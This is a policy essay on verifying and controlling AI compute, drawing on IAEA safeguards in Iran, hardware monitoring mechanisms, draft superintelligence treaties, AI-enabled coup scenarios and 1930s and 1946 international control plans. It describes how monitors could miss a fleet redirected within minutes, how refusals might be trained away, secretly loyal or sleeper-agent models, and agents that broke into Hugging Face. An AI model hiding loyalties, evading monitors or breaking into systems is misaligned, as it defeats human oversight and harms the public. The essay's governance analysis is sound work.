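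The discovery of undeclared activities in Iraq and elsewhere led the IAEA to check whether a state's declarations were complete as well as correct. In 1997 it adopted a model Additional Protocol, which a state can sign in addition to its basic safeguards agreement. The state must then report more of its nuclear work, including the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit other parts of a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already on the site, and can test dust for traces of uranium or plutonium.

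IAEA safeguards coverage is still incomplete. Of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements in 2024, 137 also had an Additional Protocol in force, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The IAEA could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of those 137 states. For another 61, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

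### Iran after the inspectors left

Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol in February 2021. Since then, inspectors have not visited its workshops for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, so they do not know how many centrifuges Iran has. But they continued to visit its declared nuclear sites. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent by 13 June 2025, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. The 440.9 kg is more than ten "significant quantities", the IAEA's unit for the approximate amount of nuclear material needed to make one bomb.

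Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors. The IAEA (2025) reported that by November 2025 they had returned to almost all the undamaged sites in Tehran, but not to the bombed ones. The inspectors stopped work again when the United States and Israel launched new attacks on 28 February 2026. Since then they have inspected only the nuclear power station at Bushehr, most recently in September, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026).

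Nobody outside Iran has therefore checked the 60 per cent uranium for nearly 18 months. Early in 2026 the IAEA used satellite images to observe regular traffic at the tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of it, and asked to inspect them. Iran refused. Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the first bombing. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material (Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)).

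In Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, says that blaming Iran for the lack of monitoring reverses cause and effect. Iran also told the agency to keep its information confidential, after the United States offered up to $20 million for details of the nuclear programme. Whatever Iran's other motives, a country under attack has reason to fear that an inspector's notes will help the attacker choose targets. Data centre owners could make the same argument, since drones have already hit some data centres in the Gulf.

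The response to inspectors' warnings has been far slower than any conversion would be. The IAEA's board voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council on 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after inspectors lost sight of the uranium. Russia and China opposed the vote and can veto Security Council action, so such action is unlikely, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). None of this establishes that Iran has diverted anything. Inspectors know when they lost sight of the uranium, but not what has happened to it since.

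### What a compute inspector could see

An inspector of compute would want to know how many chips a site has, how hard they are working and what they are working on. The first two are much easier to establish. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 possible mechanisms on a scale from ready to speculative. These are the most relevant to detection:

| Mechanism | What it could show | Readiness | Main weakness |
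|---|---|---|---|
| Billing records | Who rented which chips and for how long | Ready | Does not cover owners using their own chips |
| Power monitoring | That a large site is busy | Ready for rough estimates | Weather models and AI can look alike |
| Workload classifiers | Whether a job looks like AI training | Ready if the operator cooperates | Untested against deliberate evasion |
| Physical inspection | Which chips are present and how they are connected | Ready | Needs many staff and is not continuous |
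| On-chip metering | How many operations a chip has performed | Needs research | No working prototype |
| Proof of training | Whether a model came from the declared training run | Needs research | Not yet secure or practical at full scale |

A workload classifier is a program that guesses what kind of job is running from signs such as power use, network traffic and how busy the processors and memory are. Researchers trained one on records from a computing centre, and it identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. At that accuracy, it would misclassify about 50 jobs a day at a site that ran 1,000. The records also came from users who were not trying to hide anything. And the classifier only recognised that a job was training, which doesn't show whether its purpose was forbidden.

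On-chip metering would count operations inside the chip, where the operator could not easily alter the total. The H100 already has counters that could do this, but its designers meant them for finding faults. Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat. Other designs would add protected circuits or put a separate supervising processor in a sealed enclosure.

With proof of training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model's parameters and notes which data it used. An inspector picks two consecutive copies, repeats the training from the first and checks that the result matches the second. If a developer saved 1,000 copies and falsified 5 per cent of the intervals between them, repeating ten intervals at random would expose the fraud about 40 per cent of the time. Repeating 60 would expose it about 95 per cent of the time, for 6 per cent of the original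 compute. But this verifies only the run that the developer declared. To rule out a secret one, the inspector would also need to account for every other chip, as the IAEA needed to look beyond Iraq's declared fuel.

Ansari finds that the mechanisms treaties need most are generally the least mature. A national regulator can demand a cloud company's billing records and punish it for lying. Treaty inspectors have to check on the government itself, which may control the company and its records, so they need evidence from the hardware. Physical inspection and rough power monitoring suit a treaty and are ready now, but on-chip metering, proof of training and hardware shut-off switches are not ready yet.

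On-chip mechanisms may not be widespread before governments lose the ability to require them. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop the mechanisms, and another four years before enough chips have them. Work that began in 2026 would therefore finish between about 2032 and 2034. Governments can require such features only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, which Ansari expects to last until somewhere between 2032 and 2036. These dates are rough, and the readiness ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, so secret projects may be further along. Even so, a treaty signed soon would have to depend mainly on people inside data centres.

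Ansari argues that it is enough for tampering with the hardware to leave evidence, as it does with the IAEA's seals. A government laboratory could probably defeat the protection on a single chip, but doing the same to thousands would be slow and expensive. A flaw introduced at the factory would be more serious, because it could affect every chip in a production run.

### Monitoring in a draft agreement on superintelligence

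The most detailed plan for using these tools is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI smarter than humans would probably escape control, produced the draft. Under the plan, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted.

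Coalition members would find existing chips through sales records, compulsory reports, intelligence, power use, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, and would track new chips from the factory. Nobody could keep more than about 16 H100s, worth around $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At monitored sites, inspectors would first check whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones. They would have continuing physical access until on-chip mechanisms could replace some of their visits. Members would also restrict research that could advance superintelligence, and would interview researchers to check compliance.

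The 16-chip limit works somewhat like a significant quantity, because it restricts what someone could do with chips that nobody is watching. The table uses the same assumptions as the illustrative cluster:

| Chips | Time to train to 10²² FLOP | Time to train to 10²⁴ FLOP | Agents they could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 9 days | 2.5 years | 320 |
| Illustrative cluster | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 1 million |
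| Colossus 2 | 9 seconds | 14 minutes | 29 million |

Someone with 16 hidden chips would need two and a half years to reach the banned amount of training, which gives the coalition a long time to find the chips. In practice the coalition would have less time, because people could combine several hidden sites and methods for training over ordinary internet connections are improving. A large monitored site could finish a forbidden training run within a day. Monthly visits would be too infrequent to catch such a run in time, which is a good reason for the draft to give inspectors continuing access.

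The draft would do much less about coercion by an owner. Scher and colleagues want to prevent more dangerous models while preserving the benefits of current ones, so they allow existing models to keep running. A cluster running only an approved model would pass inspection even if it were running a million agents against a power grid. Halting development would at least prevent those agents from becoming more capable, and Scher and colleagues count surveillance and oppression among the risks that a halt would reduce.

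### Training can give warning, but redirection may not

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy the illustrative cluster for 29 days, so an inspector who checked once a week would first see it when it was no more than about a quarter finished. The inspector would still have to distinguish it from permitted work, but would have several chances before it ended.

An operator can redirect a running fleet of AI chips to coercive use in minutes, and the chips can keep working at the same rate. If they do, even a meter on every chip would count the same number of operations per second before and after the switch.

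| | Uranium in the example | Training a leading model | Redirecting a fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount that matters | 42 kg | About 50,000 H100s for 29 days | About 50 H100s for a thousand agents |
| Conversion time | 1 to 3 weeks | Weeks | Minutes |
| Physical sign | Missing material or a broken seal | Sustained, coordinated work by many chips | Little or none |
| How often to check | At least weekly | Weekly | Continuously |

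Power monitoring may have to detect a very small change. A thousand agents would draw about 42 kilowatts at Colossus 2, out of 1,246 megawatts for the site's computing. Even if all of that were new demand, it would raise the site's power use by about 0.003 per cent.

Redirection may need preparation that takes longer, such as breaking into a target's network or training away a model's refusals. Ansari cites an estimate that extra training of this general kind, known as fine-tuning, typically needs less than 1 per cent of the original compute. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, that would take at most about seven hours on the illustrative cluster. Companies also fine-tune models every day for ordinary reasons. The IAEA assumes that a state has finished all such preparation before it diverts any material. An inspector who made the same assumption about a fleet would have only the few minutes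 it takes to send the new instructions.

Network traffic could reveal some conversions. Agents that normally handle invoices have no reason to contact the control system of a power station, and software could flag the first attempt. Surveillance would be harder to spot, because a government could load intercepted messages onto the cluster as ordinary files, and the agents would not need to contact anyone new. Ansari finds that researchers have not yet produced a full framework for governing inference, and that future models may make inference harder to distinguish from training.

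An owner may also turn to coercive use openly. If Iran expelled every inspector tomorrow and openly began to build a bomb, other governments would probably have at least a week or two to respond. They would have less time if a government expelled the inspectors from a data centre, because its AI agents could start work before the inspectors had left.

### What could replace warning time

If nobody can be sure of noticing a conversion in time, controls have to limit what the converted fleet can do or slow the conversion.

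Ansari describes a limit that could be set in advance, in which chips have a usage allowance that falls as they work and needs regular renewal from outside. In one design, a chip whose licence expired would drop to 1 per cent of its normal performance. If every licence on the illustrative cluster lasted a week, an owner who broke with the regulator would have at most a week before the cluster could run only 10,000 of its million agents. The allowance would not prevent an attack, and 10,000 agents could still do serious damage. It would be more useful against a long occupation or a surveillance programme, which needs the agents to keep working, than against an attack that lasts an afternoon.

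Limits on access would be tighter. Agents that handle invoices could run on a network with no route to outside control systems, so new instructions alone would not let them reach a power station. Someone would have to change the network first, and inspectors could check for that change as they check seals for tampering. The equivalent for surveillance would be to keep bulk communications data away from large clusters, which would be difficult where the same government holds both.

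Logs cannot prevent a conversion, but they can shorten the time before someone notices it. If an inspector reads a log once a month, a conversion could go unnoticed for weeks, as it could with a monthly count of uranium. For a warning within minutes, the operator would have to send the log off-site continuously, and software would have to check it for listed warning signs, such as a sudden change in the instructions given to thousands of agents. An interruption in the log would also have to trigger an alarm. Sending the full instructions would expose customers' business, so operators would probably agree more readily to send records of permissions and connections and keep the instructions sealed for a later investigation.

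A built-in delay comes closest to restoring warning time. Banks use locks that stay shut for several minutes after someone enters the right code, so that a robber cannot hurry the staff. A data centre could similarly make a fleet of AI agents wait 48 hours before gaining access to a new class of system, and notify inspectors as soon as the wait began. If inspectors took up to 12 hours to read the notice and another 12 to check it, they would still have at least 24 hours to object. The operator could still immediately give agents new tasks within their existing permissions, so most customers would never notice the delay.

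A stronger version would need approval from several parties. Ansari discusses a design in which a large training run would start only after every required party had signed with its own digital key. Nobody has built a prototype, and Ansari rates the idea as speculative. Designers would have to decide what happens when a party does not answer. If silence counts as refusal, one party can block legitimate work by doing nothing. But if it counts as consent, an attacker can get past a party's check just by keeping it from answering.

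Emergencies are the hardest case for any delay. A hospital under attack might need defensive agents on its network within minutes, so a 48-hour delay would be too long. Regulators could approve some defenders in advance and let them act without the delay, but only on systems whose owners had asked for help. A general exemption for emergencies would be much riskier, because a government that planned to use agents against its own people could declare an emergency to avoid the delay.

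## Who should hold the power to switch the capacity on or off?

A 48-hour delay does not protect anyone from a person who can waive it. Every control described so far gives someone similar discretion. A licensing official can withhold chips, a regulator can close a cluster, and a president can requisition one. If the person with that discretion wants to use AI agents for coercion, the control may help them more than it hinders them.

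### When soldiers and clerks could say no

In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp and a group of German officers seized Berlin with a few thousand soldiers. Kapp fled within a week, after senior civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and workers went on a general strike.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a leader replace soldiers and officials with robots and AI systems, and so need the cooperation of few people or none. A strike would also achieve little if machines could do the strikers' work.

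A rough calculation suggests how much protection comes from needing many people to carry out an order. If an illegal order has to pass through 100 officers, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of refusing or leaking it, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. A hundred copies of one model would probably all respond in the same way, so the chance would stay close to 5 per cent. Real officers do not decide independently, and plotters often succeed by convincing everyone that the outcome is already settled. But they still have to win over many people, whereas with AI they would have to retrain or trick only one model.

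However, human refusal has often failed to prevent coups. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and soldiers carried out most of them. An AI agent that reliably refused illegal orders could be a better safeguard than a frightened conscript. The danger therefore depends on what agents will refuse to do and who can change that.

### How a few people could seize a state

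A president could openly insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots obey him. If their developers train them to follow both the law and his orders but never settle which comes first, the robots may obey an illegal order. Forethought considers this plausible because leaders have legitimate authority, and it is hard to specify what a machine should do when a president and a court disagree about the law. In a war, the army might also deploy the robots before anyone had tested such cases.

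The head of an AI company could also make its models secretly loyal to him. If he had replaced most of its researchers with AI systems, he could tell those systems to build the loyalty into the next model. Each model would then help build its successor and pass on the loyalty, until a later generation was running military equipment. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that conceal a goal until they can act on it. In April 2025 Forethought judged such deception basic and easy to discover, and thought nobody could yet hide a loyalty in a leading model without colleagues noticing.

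Exclusive access to AI models is another route to seizing power. Developers use new models for months before releasing them, and may never release the most dangerous abilities. If only a few executives or officials could use those abilities, they could break into military systems or design weapons that nobody else knew about. They would not need to control the whole army, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when other forces stayed out. Exclusive access would also make hidden loyalties harder to find, since outside auditors would have weaker tools.

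A government might gain unchecked power gradually, without a coup. Many governments have legal powers that they rarely use because they lack staff. With cheap AI agents, a president could investigate every opponent for minor offences and slowly weaken the courts and electoral bodies. This would require no robots, so it could begin much sooner than a coup that relied on them.

### Testing the premises

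The argument assumes AI that surpasses top human experts at the skills needed to seize power, and most versions involving military force also require robots that can replace soldiers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, which makes seizing power through hacking more plausible, although a company's servers are a much easier target than an army's weapons. Robots are further behind. Forethought cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that this could fall below $1, but accepts that robots need significant technical progress to match people at all tasks.

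It also assumes that very few people will control the best AI. Forethought noted in April 2025 that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, and expected rising costs to reduce the number of leading developers. The field has not shrunk to a single company since then, and Kapoor and Narayanan say models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. While competitors remain this close, exclusive access gives only a short lead. A lead of a few months could still be decisive if AI greatly accelerated AI research, and a government could end the competition by merging the companies' projects.

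The plotters must also be able to trust their AI. If nobody can rule out that a model has aims of its own, a plotter who gives it control of an army may lose power to it. That risk could deter a careful plotter, but it should not reassure everyone else much, because the coup might succeed before the AI turned on the plotter.

Finally, efforts to prevent a coup can also concentrate power. A president who fears an AI company has a reason to put loyal people in charge of it, and a company that fears the president has a reason to keep its best models secret. Both could call this a precaution. Safeguards can still be worth having, but no safeguard can be better than the person or body that operates it.

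### Four possible holders

| Holder | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Knows the system, can stop it within minutes and can refuse a government's request | A few executives answer to almost nobody and are best placed to hide loyalties in a model |
| The national executive | Answers to voters and can act quickly in a crisis | Adds agents to the police and soldiers it already commands |
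| Several bodies that must agree | Nobody can act alone | Deadlock, or one party controlling all the bodies |
| An international authority | No single state can use it against the others | States may stay out, seize its sites or take over its management |

Musk's decisions about Starlink's coverage in Ukraine show how much a company can decide alone. Company control also has a benefit, because a company can refuse a government's demands, as Anthropic did when it would not drop its two bans. A government's executive branch has a better claim to represent the public, and it often already has the power to requisition assets. But Forethought lists heads of state among the likeliest leaders of an AI-enabled coup. The executive also cannot safely leave the capacity with a private ally, as the Wagner mutiny showed in Russia.

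If several bodies share the power, starting and stopping need different rules. Giving a fleet of agents access to police databases might require approval from a minister, a court and a legislative committee, while any one of them could suspend that access. A suspension could do harm, for example by disabling a hospital's defences during an attack, so the law could make suspensions lapse after a few days unless a second body confirmed them.

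The expiring chip licences described earlier could work this way. Five bodies could each hold a digital key, and three would have to sign every weekly renewal. A president who controlled two keys would need another signature to keep the cluster running, and a company with one key could not shut it down just by refusing to sign. But if one party won the presidency and the legislature and appointed the judges, that party could control three of the five keys.

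In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) consider giving major powers the keys in the scheme described earlier for approving large training runs. They expect the United States and China to be more willing to share control over another country's training runs than over their own.

### Aircraft for the League of Nations

Fear that airliners could be converted into bombers led to the first serious attempt to give this power to an international body. Under proposals made at the disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in February 1932, states would hand over their bombers and large airliners to the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations. The League would run its own air force and airline, and states would keep only light aircraft (Zaidi 2021, *Technological Internationalism*). France and Spain were among the governments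 that submitted such plans in 1932 and 1933 (Holman 2010, *World police for world peace*).

The plans usually covered civil as well as military aircraft because a ban on bombers alone would have given an advantage to whichever country had the most airliners. In November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister still in government, warned Parliament that "the bomber will always get through" and spoke favourably, though without much hope, of abolishing air forces and placing civil aviation under international control. In its 1935 manifesto, the Labour Party promised to propose both, along with an international air police. Support also came from conservatives such as Winston Churchill, who in 1936 became president of the British section of the New Commonwealth, a society that campaigned for an international police force.

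According to Holman, the most influential British plan may have been the one Philip Noel Baker, a Labour politician and scholar, published in 1934. He wanted a force of 1,000 aircraft whose crews owed allegiance only to the League. It would cost up to £20 million a year, a fifth of what Europe was spending on its air forces. He proposed putting the bases in smaller countries such as Sweden, so that no great power could seize them. The force would have only fighters, because once states had disbanded their own air forces, it would face nothing more dangerous than converted airliners.

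A second British scheme would have given one company, World Airways, ownership of every aircraft and aerodrome. No country could supply more than 10 per cent of its staff. In wartime, the participating states that were not at war could order its aircraft into action against an aggressor by a two-thirds vote.

All these plans required governments to let an international body decide questions of war and peace. J. M. Spaight, an Air Ministry official, pointed out that governments had already rejected weaker commitments in 1923 and 1924. Some Conservatives did not want to give up control of a growing industry. On the left, the pacifist Helena Swanwick argued that an aggressor that expected the League to rule against it might strike first. The communist Tom Wintringham mocked the assumption that an international police force would be benevolent.

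Germany walked out of the conference in October 1933, and by 1937 it was clear that neither Germany nor Italy would join an international air force. L. E. O. Charlton, a retired air commodore and one of its keenest supporters, calculated that the League would then need about 3,000 aircraft to outnumber the largest national air force by a third. A year later he concluded that there was no time left and Britain had to rearm. Zaidi finds a trace of these plans in Article 45 of the United Nations Charter, which asks members to hold air force units ready for joint action, but the UN never formed an air force.

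David Davies, who founded the New Commonwealth, proposed that the international force should have no power to intervene in a member state's domestic affairs. Even if his plan had succeeded, it would not have protected people from their own governments. An authority over compute with the same limit could act if one state's AI agents attacked another state, but not if a government used its agents against its own citizens.

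### The atomic plans of 1946

The second attempt began in January 1946, when US Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study the control of atomic energy. The committee appointed five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. The others were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and three company executives. After seven weeks they produced the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

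*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium and run all the dangerous plants itself. Inspectors would not have to judge why a state was mining uranium, because no state could lawfully do it. The report rejected a simple ban on bombs enforced by inspectors. Under such a ban, states would have kept the uranium and the factories, and inspectors would have had to argue with them about which uses were innocent.

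States and companies could still do safer work, including running power stations under licence. The Authority would spread its own plants among several countries, so that no one country would end up with all of them if the system collapsed. The United States would transfer its knowledge and factories in stages, but the plan set no date for it to stop making bombs.

The plan relied partly on "denaturing" nuclear fuel, which meant mixing in another form of the same element to make the fuel useless for bombs. Other scientists soon criticised the idea, and *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) concludes that it does not work. A compute plan that relies on chips being able to run harmless models but not dangerous ones could also fail.

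President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan at the United Nations, and Baruch changed it. He proposed returning mining and refining to private companies and demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violations, with no veto. He also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources. The United States would have gained secret information before giving up much in return, and could then have abandoned the plan.

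Five days after Baruch's speech in June 1946, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. National laws would set the punishments, and the great powers would keep their veto. The United States, the only country with bombs, would therefore have disarmed before anyone could be sure that the Soviet Union was not building its own.

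Many of the scientists who had worked on the bomb campaigned for international control, and much of the American public took the idea seriously. Time's *Atomic Age* reported that Britain, Canada and the Netherlands were unhappy with American inflexibility, and that only Australia and Brazil backed Baruch's demand for an immediate showdown. At the end of December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved a report containing his proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council prevented the plan's adoption, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. By early 1947 the plan had no real prospect of adoption (Department of Energy's *International Control*).

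Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan would probably have failed even with better diplomacy. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb and regarded foreign inspectors as a threat. American officials wanted the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army, and expected to be the only ones who had it for years. Baruch insisted that no country be able to veto punishment for violations, but this hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could threaten war regardless of the voting rules. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

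### An international monopoly on advanced AI

Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that governments should consider the idea again for AI. An international body would control the supply of advanced chips and develop the most powerful AI itself. As in the 1946 plan, inspectors would not need to work out what each cluster was for, because only the international body could legally have a very large one. No country would have to race the others, and the body might get so far ahead that nobody tried to compete. Emery-Xu and colleagues also suggest building its data centres where any major power could destroy them, so that each would have a crude way to shut them down. Noel Baker, by contrast, wanted his air bases to be hard for a great power to seize.

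The body could become the danger it was meant to prevent if its managers misused it, or if one state gained control of it and excluded the rest. Forethought opposes a single national AI project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, because with only one leading developer, nobody outside would know enough to audit its models, and every customer would depend on the same supplier. These reasons also apply to an international body. Supervision by many governments would be safer than supervision by one president, but those governments would all rely on the same technical staff for information.

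The historical record is also discouraging. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case in which major powers agreed to restrict development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The major powers gave up biological weapons when nuclear weapons already served the same purpose better, and they accepted no inspections. The Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit, where few strategists saw much use for them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences that did not work well, and the United States withdrew once such defences began to look practical.

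This finding is a good reason to doubt that the United States or China would give up its most capable AI. The finding is not conclusive, because there are few cases and "no substitute" is a matter of judgement. After any successful ban, someone can say the weapon was never worth much. The finding concerns rivalry between states, so it does not rule out national limits on how a government uses AI at home.

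An AI monopoly would be harder to create than an atomic one in some respects. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that governments controlled nuclear technology from the start, while private companies lead in AI and businesses around the world already use it. A country with enough nuclear weapons to survive an attack and strike back gains little from building more, but nobody has identified a similar point for AI. However, leading AI depends on expensive chips from a few suppliers, and Emery-Xu and colleagues think this could make AI more prone to monopoly than nuclear technology was.

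### Safeguards within a country

Most of the safeguards that Forethought proposes do not depend on a treaty. They differ in how well they would restrain a government:

| Safeguard | Would it restrain a firm? | Would it restrain a government? |
|---|---|---|
| Several independent suppliers | Yes, because one firm's hidden loyalties would affect only part of the system | Weakly, because it can choose the most obedient suppliers |
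| Rules on lawful orders, built into the AI | Yes, if executives cannot obtain a version without them | Yes, if it cannot retrain the AI or rewrite the rules alone |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Yes, with full access | Only if the auditors are independent, and not against open loyalty |
| Oversight by legislators and courts | Yes, through reports and legal orders | Yes, if they are independent and act in time |

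An army that bought AI from four companies would still have most of its systems if one company had tampered with its share. But the companies must also design their systems independently, because if all four had used the same developer's AI to do so, that developer could have tampered with every system. Having several suppliers would also do little against a president who wanted obedience, since he could blacklist a supplier that refused and turn to another.

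Rules built into the AI come closest to replacing the soldier who refuses an order. Forethought proposes training government systems to follow the law and to refuse to help with a coup. It also suggests, more tentatively, that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. "Follow the law" is a weak rule where the law permits abuse, which was part of Anthropic's objection to allowing "all lawful uses". A ban on specific acts would still apply if a sympathetic lawyer declared them legal. But a government with its own copy of the model could often train the refusals away, so the safeguard also depends on who holds a copy.

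To look for hidden loyalties, auditors would need the model itself, its training data and preferably the code used to train it. They could also record a digital fingerprint of the finished model and later compare it with the version in use to detect any changes. These checks would help a government vet its suppliers, but they would not protect citizens from a president who openly ordered officials to install AI that put his instructions first, because that loyalty would not be hidden.

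Legislators and judges are therefore the main restraint on a government. Forethought proposes giving members of all major parties information about what leading AI systems can do, who is using them and how much compute each use takes. It also suggests that no one person should command enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. Large groups of these weapons would need orders from several officials, and a court might be able to veto an unlawful order.

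Timing matters as much as legal authority. A court in California suspended the government's measures against Anthropic 23 days after the formal designation. That was quick for a lawsuit, but Kapp's coup was over in less than a week. To stop a coup that uses AI agents, courts need a say before the agents get access to weapons or police systems.

Someone planning to seize power could try to remove all these safeguards. Forethought replies that some are hard for one person to remove. For example, a president cannot rewrite a supplier's contract alone, and a company's head cannot easily end reporting that legislators rely on. Some leaders might also seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, without trying to create one. This last argument seems reasonable for an opportunist, but much less so for a leader who has already spent years weakening the courts.
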